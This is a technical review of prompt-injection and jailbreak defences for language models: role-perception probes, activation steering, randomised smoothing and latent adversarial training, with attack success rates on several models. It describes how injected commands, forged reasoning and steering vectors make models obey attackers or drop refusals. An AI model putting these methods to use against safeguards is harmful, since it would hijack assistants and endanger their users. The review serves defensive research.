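Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the model obeys a command only if the second entry exceeds 1. The state is (0, 0) when the command is framed as coming from a tool and (4, 2) when the same command is framed as coming from the user. A probe that reads only the first entry correctly predicts obedience in both cases. Steering along the probe's direction can change (0, 0) to (4, 0). The probe then classifies the command as the user's, but the model still ignores it because the second entry is still 0. Adding the full difference between the two states, (4, 2), makes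 the model obey.

In attacks based on 16 harmful requests, Mogford steered along the probe's chain-of-thought direction, which changed CoTness but hardly changed attack success. At the same CoTness of about 0.93, forgeries in the style of the model's reasoning succeeded 75% of the time and reworded ones 25%. These results suggested that CoTness doesn't itself cause attacks to succeed, but the steering method was too weak to settle the question. Even steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed the outcome, lowered success only from 75% to 62%.

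Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. Putting the reworded text's states into a successful run cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the test doesn't show that those particular states caused the drop.

Two other observations made Mogford doubt that role is the cause. About 95% of the difference between the hidden states of styled and reworded texts lay outside the probe's role directions. This is weak evidence, because rewording a passage changes its hidden states in many ways unrelated to obedience. CoTness also stopped predicting success among texts of the same style, which is a real problem for the chain-of-thought experiment, though the sample was small.

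Charles Ye, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe directions are measurements and not the vector that controls behaviour, and said his team's early steering results were not robust. His causal argument rests on the experiment with 212 frames. An attack's success cannot have caused userness, because the researchers measured userness before the model wrote anything. A hidden common cause would have to vary with real tags, respond to false claims about the speaker and influence compliance, and he thinks anything that does all three is role perception or a part of it. Economists call this approach instrumental variables, and use it when they cannot control the supposed cause directly.

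The approach works only if the frames affect obedience solely through role perception. A frame that imitates a chat message may also separate the command from the surrounding article and make it more prominent. Injections would then succeed more often as userness rose, even if prominence were the only cause. Ye's argument makes role perception a likely cause but doesn't prove it.

### Steering between tool and user

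In August 2026 another team reported on LessWrong that steering did work on gpt-oss-20b. They placed a command in a web page in two versions, one framed as the user's and one as a tool's, and recorded the hidden states of the command's tokens at layer 11. Their steering vector was the mean of the user-framed states minus the mean of the tool-framed states. Adding it to the tool-framed command pushed userness at layer 14 to nearly 1 and raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%. Steering the other way brought success close to zero. They made 50 attempts at each steering strength, so chance does not plausibly explain a difference this large.

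This steering attack corresponds more closely to text than most do. Its vector is the difference between the average hidden state for tool-framed text and the average for user-framed text, so adding it at its natural length turns the first average into the second. However, the team set their doses relative to the length of the hidden state, and the larger doses may have shifted the state further than any frame could.

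The result shows that the changes a frame makes to a command's hidden states are enough to control whether the model obeys it. It does not isolate the effect of role, because the two frames may also differ in how prominent they make the command. It also does not explain forged reasoning. In the two-entry example, a difference in means succeeds where the probe's direction fails, which may partly explain why this team succeeded and Mogford did not. But Mogford's second direction also came from a difference between groups, so the type of attack probably matters too. An explicit claim about the speaker may be easier to capture in a single vector than a style of reasoning.

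### Reading obedience without reading role

Other researchers look for signs that the model has stopped following its task, rather than for who is speaking. In 2024 Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues introduced TaskTracker, which uses probes on changes in a model's hidden states to detect whether retrieved text has drawn it away from the user's request. According to Russinovich, TaskTracker works almost perfectly even on unfamiliar kinds of data. Nevertheless, contestants in LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, wrote emails that evaded it.

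*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, uses probes to distinguish a model that is carrying out the original task from one that is carrying out an injected instruction. The signal generalises across models, injection templates and benchmarks. The researchers derived a single steering direction from it, which significantly reduced successful injections while preserving the model's general ability to follow instructions. The direction therefore affects whether the model obeys an injected instruction, but it may have nothing to do with the role the model assigns to the text.

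Such results need to be compared with the effects of random vectors. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) used steering to try to make a model follow system instructions over conflicting user instructions. The vector reinforced whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, whether it came from the system or the user, and random vectors also increased compliance.

A model can also follow an injection after recognising it. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, which examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of these turns, the model's reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model still took no defensive action. A mistake about who is speaking does not easily explain these cases, unless the hidden states still represented the text as the user's while the written reasoning treated it as suspect.

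### gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B

All the tests of prediction and steering by Ye and colleagues, Mogford and the August team used gpt-oss-20b, which was also by far the easiest model to hijack with a plain injection. Russinovich repeated the measurements on a second model, Qwen3-30B, and got a different result.

He compared the userness of each injected instruction with that of the legitimate record beside it in the same tool result. On gpt-oss-20b, the instruction scored as more tool-like than the record in 96% of samples, which does not fit the idea that a model simply takes injected text for the user's. Successful attacks still had higher userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers he examined, so relatively high userness predicted success on this model even when the text did not look like the user's in absolute terms. On Qwen3-30B, userness did not predict success.

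Steering results differed between the models in the same way. Moving hidden states along the role direction changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b but had no effect on Qwen3-30B. At a matched dose, the separate direction that CounterSteer uses did affect Qwen3-30B. The method was therefore clearly strong enough to change that model's behaviour, which makes this negative result more informative than Mogford's. A different dose, or a role direction fitted in another way, might still work.

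Text can still mislead Qwen3-30B about who is speaking. In the table above, user-like text keeps 76% userness inside tool tags. Russinovich also replayed winning emails from LLMail-Inject, which contestants had written to beat other models. Only 6% to 8% worked on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B without a defence. On both models, at least 90% of the successful emails forged conversation turns or tool calls, and the models' reasoning attributed the attacker's request to the user or the system. However, the straight line that separates user from tool in Qwen3-30B's hidden states does not seem to control whether it obeys.

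Models may differ in how they use roles. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions. Some treated the system role as a mark of authority, some showed little sensitivity to it, and some followed system instructions less often than expected from a comparison without the role difference.

The evidence that injection works by shifting a model's reading of role is accordingly uneven:

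| Model | User-like wording outweighs tool tags | Role reading predicts attack success | Steering role changes attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | No | No, at a matched dose |
| gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma-4-26B | Not tested | Yes, using systemness | Not tested |

"Injection is steering by text" describes gpt-oss-20b well when the attack works by claiming the user's authority. It may also hold more loosely for Qwen3-30B, where steering along a direction other than role changes whether the model obeys. For the remaining models, it is a hypothesis supported at most by correlations. It is also unlikely to cover every attack, because an invoice with a false account number can misdirect a payment without giving the model any instruction.

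## Random noise as a defence

A defender could add random noise to a model's hidden states in the hope of disrupting an injection more than the user's task. Unlike subtracting the direction that leads the model to obey the injection, adding noise does not require knowing that direction. It also requires no examples of attacks, and for image classifiers it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### Randomised smoothing

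Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to take any image classifier that copes well with Gaussian noise and protect it against small deliberate changes. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. Suppose there are two classes, and the winner gets a share p of the votes. Then no change to the image shorter than the certified radius R can alter the majority answer:

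R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. A bell-curve variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula matches the flat-boundary model used earlier for refusal. If an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary, noise leaves it on the same side with probability p = Φ(r/σ), so r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape. It also holds for more than two classes. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that the radius is then cautious, because the formula counts all votes against the winner as votes for a single rival.

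In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which kept the chance of a false certificate to 0.1%. If the cautious estimate of p is 0.5 or less, the method abstains.

A small sample can certify only a very small radius. At the same error rate, n unanimous copies support a p of only 0.001^(1/n). For ten copies, p is 0.501 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.0015. Certifying a radius of 1.16 at the same σ takes 688 copies if they all agree, and more if any disagree.

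Even with the full sample, the guarantee covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier gave the right answer with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over those numbers, alters each by about a third of a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps.

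### What a certificate for hidden states would cover

Suppose the email assistant's operator adds noise with σ = 0.5 to the hidden states of a tool result at one layer. The operator runs many copies and takes a vote on whether to forward the bank statement, and 99% of the copies decline. The certificate covers any change to those hidden states with a joint length below 1.16. The joint length is the square root of the summed squares of the changes at every position.

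An attacker's text changes many positions at once. If it moves 30 positions by 10 each, the joint length is

√(30 × 10²) ≈ 55

or 47 times the certified radius. These figures are illustrative, since real distances depend on the model and the layer. To cover such a change at p = 0.99, the operator would need σ ≈ 24. In gpt-oss-20b, with 2,880 entries per hidden state, noise of that strength has a length of about 1,300 at each position. That is 130 times as long as the change it is supposed to protect against, so the assistant could probably no longer read the email.

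The protection against tampering with activations also weakens as texts get longer. The certificate would cover a steering vector added to all 30 positions only if the vector's norm were less than 1.16/√30, or about 0.21.

An injection also usually adds tokens, so the email with the hidden instruction has more positions than the email without it. The certificate does not define a distance between emails of different lengths. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that certify regions longer in some directions than in others. Such a region could fit the changes that text causes better than a ball does, but the defender would have to know those directions in advance.

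A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the assistant obeys an instruction injected in the invoice in 99% of noisy copies, the same calculation certifies that it will keep obeying after small changes.

### When a vote can stop an attack

Smoothing may still stop attacks that lie outside its guarantee, depending on what surrounds the attacked state. If the boundary between compliance and refusal is flat, noise carries the state across it less than half the time, so a majority vote over noisy runs returns the same answer as a single run without noise, and the attack still succeeds. A vote helps only if the attacked state lies in a small region of compliance surrounded by refusal, so that most random changes push it out of that region.

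Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If an attack survives the noise in 20% of copies, it has a 0.6% chance of succeeding in a vote among ten copies, where it needs at least six. If it survives in 80% of copies, that chance is 97%.

Robey, Wong and colleagues applied this idea to jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM* (2023). Their defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and generates an answer to every copy. A judge function then classifies each answer as jailbroken or not, and the defence returns one of the answers from the majority class.

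SmoothLLM's guarantee is stated in terms of changed characters, so it gives no radius in hidden-state space. It assumes that the attacker's suffix (the string added to the end of the request) is k-unstable, meaning the jailbreak fails with every suffix that differs from it in k or more characters. Taken literally, this rules out a second, quite different suffix that also works. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate instead.

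### Noise on embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the embeddings instead of the characters. Its defence, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the user's text and leaves the system prompt and chat template clean. The model predicts the next token for each copy, and RESTA appends the majority choice to all ten. After 20 tokens, the model continues the response using only the clean prompt. Hase and colleagues reason that a model that starts by refusing will usually keep refusing, so only the opening needs protection.

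The tests used two models from 2023 and ready-made jailbreak prompts from three attacks. GCG appends gibberish-looking strings to prompts. PAIR uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts in ordinary language. The third attack combines a handwritten template with random search.

| Attack and model | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna-13B | 94% | 7% | 2% |
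| PAIR, Vicuna-13B | 84% | 66% | 30% |
| Random search, Vicuna-13B | 96% | 68% | 44% |
| Random search, Llama-2-7B | 69% | 0% | 0% |

On Vicuna, noise nearly eliminated the gibberish attack, but attacks in ordinary language often survived it, which fits the idea of pockets. The same attack can also be fragile on one model and robust to noise on another, as random search was on Llama and Vicuna.

Both defences made Vicuna perform worse. The model followed all the instructions in a prompt 47% of the time without a defence, 27.5% with RESTA at the noise level used for the first two rows, and 24% with SmoothLLM. On a second test, which compares the quality of answers with a reference model's, Vicuna's score fell from 61.5% to 50.3% with RESTA and 27.8% with SmoothLLM. On Llama, a little noise stopped the attack, and scores on both tests fell by about 2 points.

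The attack prompts were written for undefended models, so these rates do not show how well RESTA would work against an adaptive attack. A simpler defence in the same paper, a filter for improbable text, matched RESTA's best result. It caught every GCG prompt while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless ones, but it was ineffective against the other attacks.

### Newer versions, and the gap between jailbreaks and injections

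Later work mostly tries to disrupt the attack while preserving the meaning of the request. Ji, Hou and colleagues, in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), replace random character noise with transformations that keep the meaning, because character noise gave only moderate protection against PAIR and harmed ordinary performance. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) randomly damages each copy of the prompt, repairs it, and combines the answers. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) assumes that successful jailbreaks are fragile and uses noise to detect them. It compares noise on the prompt, the embeddings and the hidden states of a middle layer, and finds that noise on the embeddings works best.

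All five defences target jailbreaks, and no published study appears to have tested any of them on instructions planted in a tool result. Several of their design choices would not carry over:

- **The judge.** SmoothLLM needs a function that recognises a jailbroken answer. To recognise a hijacked one, it would also have to know what the user asked for.
- **The location of the noise.** RESTA perturbs the user's text. Against an injection, the noise belongs on the tool result, and the user's request should stay clean.
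- **The protected opening.** Twenty tokens cover a refusal, but a reasoning model may act on an injection much later. In the attacks that Russinovich traced, where the injection changes an argument in a legitimate tool call, the model typically wrote the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its output.
- **The preserved meaning.** A paraphrase of "forward the latest bank statement" is still an instruction to forward it, and a repair step might restore an injection that noise had damaged.

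Paraphrasing might work better against attacks that depend on style, such as forged reasoning, which usually failed once Ye and colleagues reworded it. Paraphrasing would probably do little against a plain command.

SmoothLLM would also need more computation for an assistant that uses tools. It generates N complete answers to one prompt, and an assistant may call several tools during one task. The assistant would need a vote before every consequential call, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone if a later vote rejects it.

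### Random vectors on tool results

The closest direct test of noise against prompt injection is among the controls in Russinovich's paper. His defence, CounterSteer, subtracts a fitted direction from the hidden states of every token in a tool result. To check whether the direction mattered, he replaced it with random directions of matched size. In 141 cases, an attacker used a web page to try to make the model call a tool of the attacker's choosing. The attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random one.

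Russinovich does not report how often these 141 attacks succeed without a defence. The nearest figure is 98%, from 52 held-out cases that appear to belong to the same collection. If the two samples are comparable, the random vector stopped about four-fifths of the attacks and the fitted one about 97%. A strong push in an arbitrary direction may therefore block many injections.

Random noise would be an unreliable defence, though. On the data used for fitting, attack success ranged from 0% to 48% depending on the random direction. One random direction did exactly as much damage to harmless content as the fitted direction, but let through 30 times as many attacks. Part of the protection may also come from the model failing to act. With the matched random direction, the model failed to act 1.19 times as often as it did without an attack, compared with 0.73 times for the fitted direction.

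The fitted direction has a large advantage over random ones, but the evidence comes from few comparisons. The fitted direction lay 4.7 standard deviations below the average of six random draws, while a permutation test over seven draws gave p = 0.125, which is not significant by the usual standard. The test measures how often the fitted direction would rank first by luck. With seven random directions, p cannot fall below 1/8, or 0.125, however wide the margin. Getting below 0.05 would take at least 20 random directions.

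In an early run of AgentDojo, two random vectors also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, by 21.8 and 27.3 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the fitted direction. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the run used a tight limit on turn length that Russinovich later abandoned. He concludes that much of the drop with the fitted direction comes from disturbing the hidden states so strongly, whatever the direction.

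In these controls, Russinovich added one fixed vector to every token and ran the model once, whereas randomised smoothing draws fresh noise for each copy of the input and takes a vote. We cannot predict from his results how well a vote would work. If every attack had a 19% chance of surviving each random draw, a vote among ten draws would reduce the success rate to about 0.5%. If 19% of attacks always survived and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 19%. Repeating each case with many random draws would distinguish the two possibilities.

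### Damage to safeguards

Noise can make a model less safe in other ways. *The Rogue Scalpel* showed that fixed random vectors can turn refusals into compliance, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same with Gaussian noise in *Aligned but Fragile*. They added noise to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a standard deviation one-tenth that of the activations. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, rose from 8% to 37%. The noise also lowered the model's average score on 11 ordinary tests from 68% to 57%.

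A second classifier, from the HarmBench test set, showed a smaller rise, from 11% to 26%. At the strongest noise level, the Llama Guard rate reached 63% while the HarmBench rate fell to 23%. The model had probably stopped refusing but become too incoherent to give much useful help.

A vote across several noisy runs could restore many of the lost refusals, because a flat boundary would keep most of the noisy copies on the refusing side. An operator who added noise but ran the model only once, to save money, would lose refusals without a vote to restore them. Adding noise only to tool results should limit the problem, since a conversation without tool results would run on the unmodified model.

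Russinovich found that none of his matched random directions raised the success of injection attacks in any control he measured. Noise may therefore weaken a model's refusals while making it less likely to follow planted instructions, so an operator would need to test both effects.

### Noise tolerance as a measure of resistance

No published study appears to have tested whether models that tolerate more noise are harder to hijack with prompt injections, and there are two reasons to doubt that they are. The large differences in tolerance that Fornasiere and colleagues measured probably reflect, in part, the size of each model's activations, because the same noise disturbs large activations proportionally less than small ones. And a model that reads its input accurately despite noise can also read an attacker's instruction accurately.

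Liu and colleagues' training experiments offer indirect evidence about refusal. They first gave the Llama model ordinary safety fine-tuning, which reduced unsafe answers from 8.3% to 5.7% without noise and from 37.3% to 26.0% under the noise described above. They then added a short second stage that randomly perturbs the model's weights, measures how the training loss changes, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This reduced unsafe answers under noise further, to 23.7%, but left the rate without noise at 5.7%.

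The first stage improved both the model's handling of clean text and its tolerance of noise, while the second improved only its tolerance of noise. A model can therefore become more tolerant of noise without visibly changing how it handles clean text. However, the second stage had a small effect, and the tests used plain harmful requests with no jailbreak or injection.

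## Training against perturbed activations

Liu and colleagues trained a model against random changes to its weights. Latent adversarial training instead changes hidden states, and picks the changes that do the most damage. For each training example, an automated search finds a small change that makes the model misbehave. The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. The method is meant to make the model resist jailbreak prompts without anyone having to write them for training.

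### The worst change within a limit

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state the method as one optimisation nested inside another:

min_θ Σ_i max_(‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε) loss(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

Here x_i is a training prompt and y_i is the answer the trainer wants. The function f is the model up to the chosen layer, so f(x_i) is the set of hidden states there, and g is the rest of the model. The inner step searches for the change δ_i, with norm at most ε, that makes y_i least likely. The outer step changes the weights θ of f and g to make y_i likely again.

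Casper and colleagues trained against perturbed activations to prevent unforeseen failures, for which no training examples exist. Their threat model excludes attackers who can edit hidden states. Many of the perturbed states never arise from real inputs, which they consider an advantage. A trainer can provoke a failure inside the model without first finding the text that triggers it.

This argument has a gap. A search over all possible changes to the hidden states would cover every text attack, but this one is limited to small changes at the prompt's existing positions. A long jailbreak adds new positions and may also move the existing states much further than ε.

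### One training step

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the settings for one implementation of a later, targeted version of the method. Each training example pairs a harmful request, such as a request for a scam email, with a refusal and a harmful answer.

1. The software runs the model on the request and records the hidden states at the embedding and at layers 8, 16 and 24.
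2. It computes how a tiny change in each entry would affect the probabilities of the two answers, and moves δ slightly in the direction that makes the refusal less likely and the scam email more likely. It repeats this 16 times. Whenever δ grows longer than 6.0, the software shrinks it back to that length.
3. With the perturbation in place, it takes four gradient steps on the weights, which make the refusal more likely and the scam email less likely.

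The search then starts again, because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Training lasts 500 steps.

In a toy model of this training, a hidden state h has two entries, each equal to 3 for harmful requests. The model computes a score s = w · h and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With weights w = (1, 0), the score is 3 and the model refuses 95% of the time. If perturbations can have length up to ε = 2, the worst one is (−2, 0), which lowers the score to 1 and the refusal rate to 73%. Weights of about (0.71, 0.71) have the same length but use both entries. The score is then 4.24, and the worst perturbation lowers it to 2.24, which still gives a refusal rate of 90%. The outer step therefore favours the second set of weights.

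However, a change of length 6 in the worst direction lowers the second model's score to −1.76, and the model then refuses only 15% of the time.

### From unknown failures to chosen ones

Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted version on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat. They planted backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger, then fine-tuned each model on clean data in three ways, using latent adversarial training, random changes to hidden states, and ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input (for text, the embeddings).

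The method helped most on images. The researchers plotted ordinary accuracy against robustness and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. Its advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features of an image, and about 1% on the text classifier.

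On Llama, latent training removed backdoors better on one dataset, while embedding training removed the same backdoors better on the other. All three methods entrenched a backdoor further at some settings. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their paper gives little reason to expect better refusals.

The untargeted search only makes the wanted answer less likely, and it can succeed by making the model produce nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. Their inner step finds the change that makes a specific bad answer ỹ most likely:

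min_(‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε) loss(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i)

They perturbed the activations at four evenly spaced layers, but only at the prompt's tokens. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, they also trained it on harmless conversations or penalised departures from the original model's predictions on those conversations.

One experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared plain refusal training with refusal training that added adversarial changes to both embeddings and hidden states. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

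| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal plus adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with almost every harmless request. The results are good evidence that training on perturbed activations can improve resistance to text attacks, since the training data contained none of the attacks tested. The comparison does not separate the effects of the hidden-state and embedding changes. On Llama-2-7B-chat, where the researchers also tested embedding changes alone, the combination was the most robust on average. They could still jailbreak the Llama-3 model manually by presenting a harmful request as a history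 homework question.

The method also removed backdoors when the trainer knew roughly what the bad behaviour was but not what triggered it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five models that other researchers had backdoored, and used a separate model to score how safe the answers were. All five models improved. With the trigger present, one model's average score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when they added latent adversarial training.

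### Why searching activations is cheaper

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every batch of examples, so the compute it takes depends largely on the compute needed to find attacks. Hidden states are continuous, so a gradient shows how to adjust all their entries at once, and each inner step takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Because tokens are discrete, GCG can use gradients to suggest replacement tokens, but it then has to run the model on many candidates to find out which ones work.

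Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model on GCG attacks. Their method took nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as their method.

Searching activations takes much less compute than searching text with GCG, but not less than every text attack. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, a latent attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. BEAST, a text search that uses no gradients, took only 630 forward passes.

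### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) removed the inner search in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak all shift hidden states against the refusal direction, and that restoring the original value along this direction made the attacks much less successful. During part of the training, their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the hidden states of harmful requests and still trains the model to refuse them, so the model has to learn to recognise harm from other signs. Because the direction changes as the weights do, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

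They tested several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against text attacks and against removal of the refusal direction:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

ReFAT needs about a ninth as many passes as latent adversarial training, and it resisted text attacks about as well. It did much better in the last column, but this is less surprising because that column tests the same change ReFAT trains against. The third row is not a controlled comparison, since Yu and colleagues used a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on different data.

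Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change. Their evidence is that, in the last few layers, the direction did more damage than nearly all of 99 random vectors of equal length. This is a weak test, because random vectors point mostly in irrelevant directions and almost any relevant direction would do more damage. GCG could still break the ReFAT model by pushing it into Italian or very colloquial English, whereas the refusal direction had been defined using requests in standard English. These remaining failures suggest that other directions matter too.

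In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) refined this approach by subtracting only the 30% of the refusal direction's entries that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Such training tends to make a model refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous. To correct this while the model is running, they used a probe to detect such questions and shifted their hidden states just far enough to bring the probe's reading below a threshold.

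On JailbreakBench, the new method reduced attack success against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.6% to 7.5%, averaged over five jailbreaks and the plain requests. Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted method also scored 7.5%, so the refinement did not reduce jailbreaks any further on this test. The untargeted method scored 18.2%. The original model refused 10% of innocent questions that sound dangerous. The new method refused 26%, fewer than the targeted method's 45%, although another table in the same paper gives 36% for the new method.

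The protection also varied widely around the average. Against the same trained model, an attack based on random search succeeded on 14% of requests from HarmBench, 27% of those from JailbreakBench and 63% of those from AdvBench, a third test set. Yi and colleagues found that the attack's success rate on HarmBench was 68% without the run-time correction, so most of the resistance to this attack came from the correction rather than from training. On Mistral-7B, however, the correction, which was designed to reduce refusals, raised the same attack's success rate from 11% to 26%.

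Gu and colleagues instead trained the models with random changes added to activations at the layers where their attack had worked best. After only 20 training steps, they blended the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of ordinary ability. Average attack success around the most vulnerable layer fell from 29% to 9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Scores on a mathematics test fell by 4 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. The attack used the same kind of random change as the training, so the result does not show that the models resist deliberately chosen vectors.

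Researchers are still developing the method. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes it more efficient by updating a small add-on instead of all the weights. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses personality statements instead of harmful requests, and the inner step of its training pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements.

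### Resistance to text without resistance to steering

If latent adversarial training made refusal robust in general, it should help against steering at least as much as against text, because steering is closer to what the model meets in training. Mishra and colleagues found the reverse when they compared steering with their text attack, the forced compliant opening, on 572 harmful requests to two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

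| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| After latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The training stopped the text attack from succeeding but reduced steering's success rate by only 8 points. In Yu and colleagues' table, which uses a different judge, latent adversarial training similarly cut GCG's success by two-thirds but barely reduced the effect of removing the refusal direction.

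The training conditions help explain this. Sheshadri and colleagues limited the length of each change and applied it only to the prompt's tokens, whereas Mishra and colleagues also added their steering vector to the answer's tokens. The vector may also have been longer than the training limit, as in the toy example where a change of length 6 defeats a model trained against changes of length 2. Raising the limit would not fully solve the problem, because a large enough change can erase all the model's information about the request.

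For the operator of a hosted assistant, whose users can only send text, this is the less harmful way for the training to fail. The training did what Casper and colleagues intended, at least against one simple attack. Someone who publishes a model's weights gets almost no useful protection against steering.

Results on unlearning are less favourable. Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with RMU, a method that makes a model forget a subject by scrambling its hidden states on texts about it. In Zephyr-7B, the combination resisted relearning better than RMU alone. After repeated retraining on two hazardous texts, the model scored 43% on the biology questions, compared with 50% for RMU alone, though results varied widely between runs.

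Che and colleagues tried the same combination on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no benefit. The scores below are again for biology questions, so lower is better:

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The combined method did worse in every column, mainly because it had removed less knowledge before the attacks. The best prompt attack added 8 points for RMU and 7 for the combination, and the best tampering attack added 31 and 32 respectively. Latent adversarial training therefore made the model neither easier nor harder to attack. This result comes from one configuration on one model, and the method is sensitive to the choice of layers, data and perturbation limit. But it shows that adding latent adversarial training to another defence does not necessarily make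 the model more robust.

### When the request itself is harmless

No published study appears to have tested latent adversarial training against indirect prompt injection. There are good reasons to doubt that its gains against jailbreaks would carry over.

In refusal training, the right answer depends on the content of the request. The model should refuse to write a scam email however the user words the request, and training can make it rely on several signs of harm instead of one. The request to forward the bank statement contains no such signs, and the right answer depends on who made it. If all the training requests come from the user, the data doesn't teach the model to treat requests in an invoice differently. The training might still help when an injected instruction is harmful in itself, such as an order to write malware.

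Jailbreaks and prompt injections also call for different responses. A model should refuse a jailbreak, but an assistant should ignore an injection and finish its task, such as summarising an email. Training that makes a model quicker to refuse could lower the attack success rate but reduce benign utility, by making the assistant refuse to process the mailbox at all.

A trainer could adapt the method directly to prompt injection. The prompt would contain the user's request and a tool result with a planted instruction. The wanted answer would be the summary, and the bad answer would be the call that sends the bank statement. The inner step would change only the tool result's hidden states. The data would also need cases where the user asks the model to send the statement, or the model might learn never to forward anything.

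Choosing the limit ε would be harder than for refusal. The August steering experiment showed that adding the difference between user-framed and tool-framed states usually makes gpt-oss-20b obey a planted command. A search allowed to make changes of this size would soon find this one. If the change erased every trace of the command's source, the model couldn't tell the command from a user's, and training it to ignore the command would teach it to ignore users. The model therefore needs some evidence of the source that the change can't remove. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) describes a defence that could supply this evidence by adding a signal of each token's privilege at every layer instead of only at the input.

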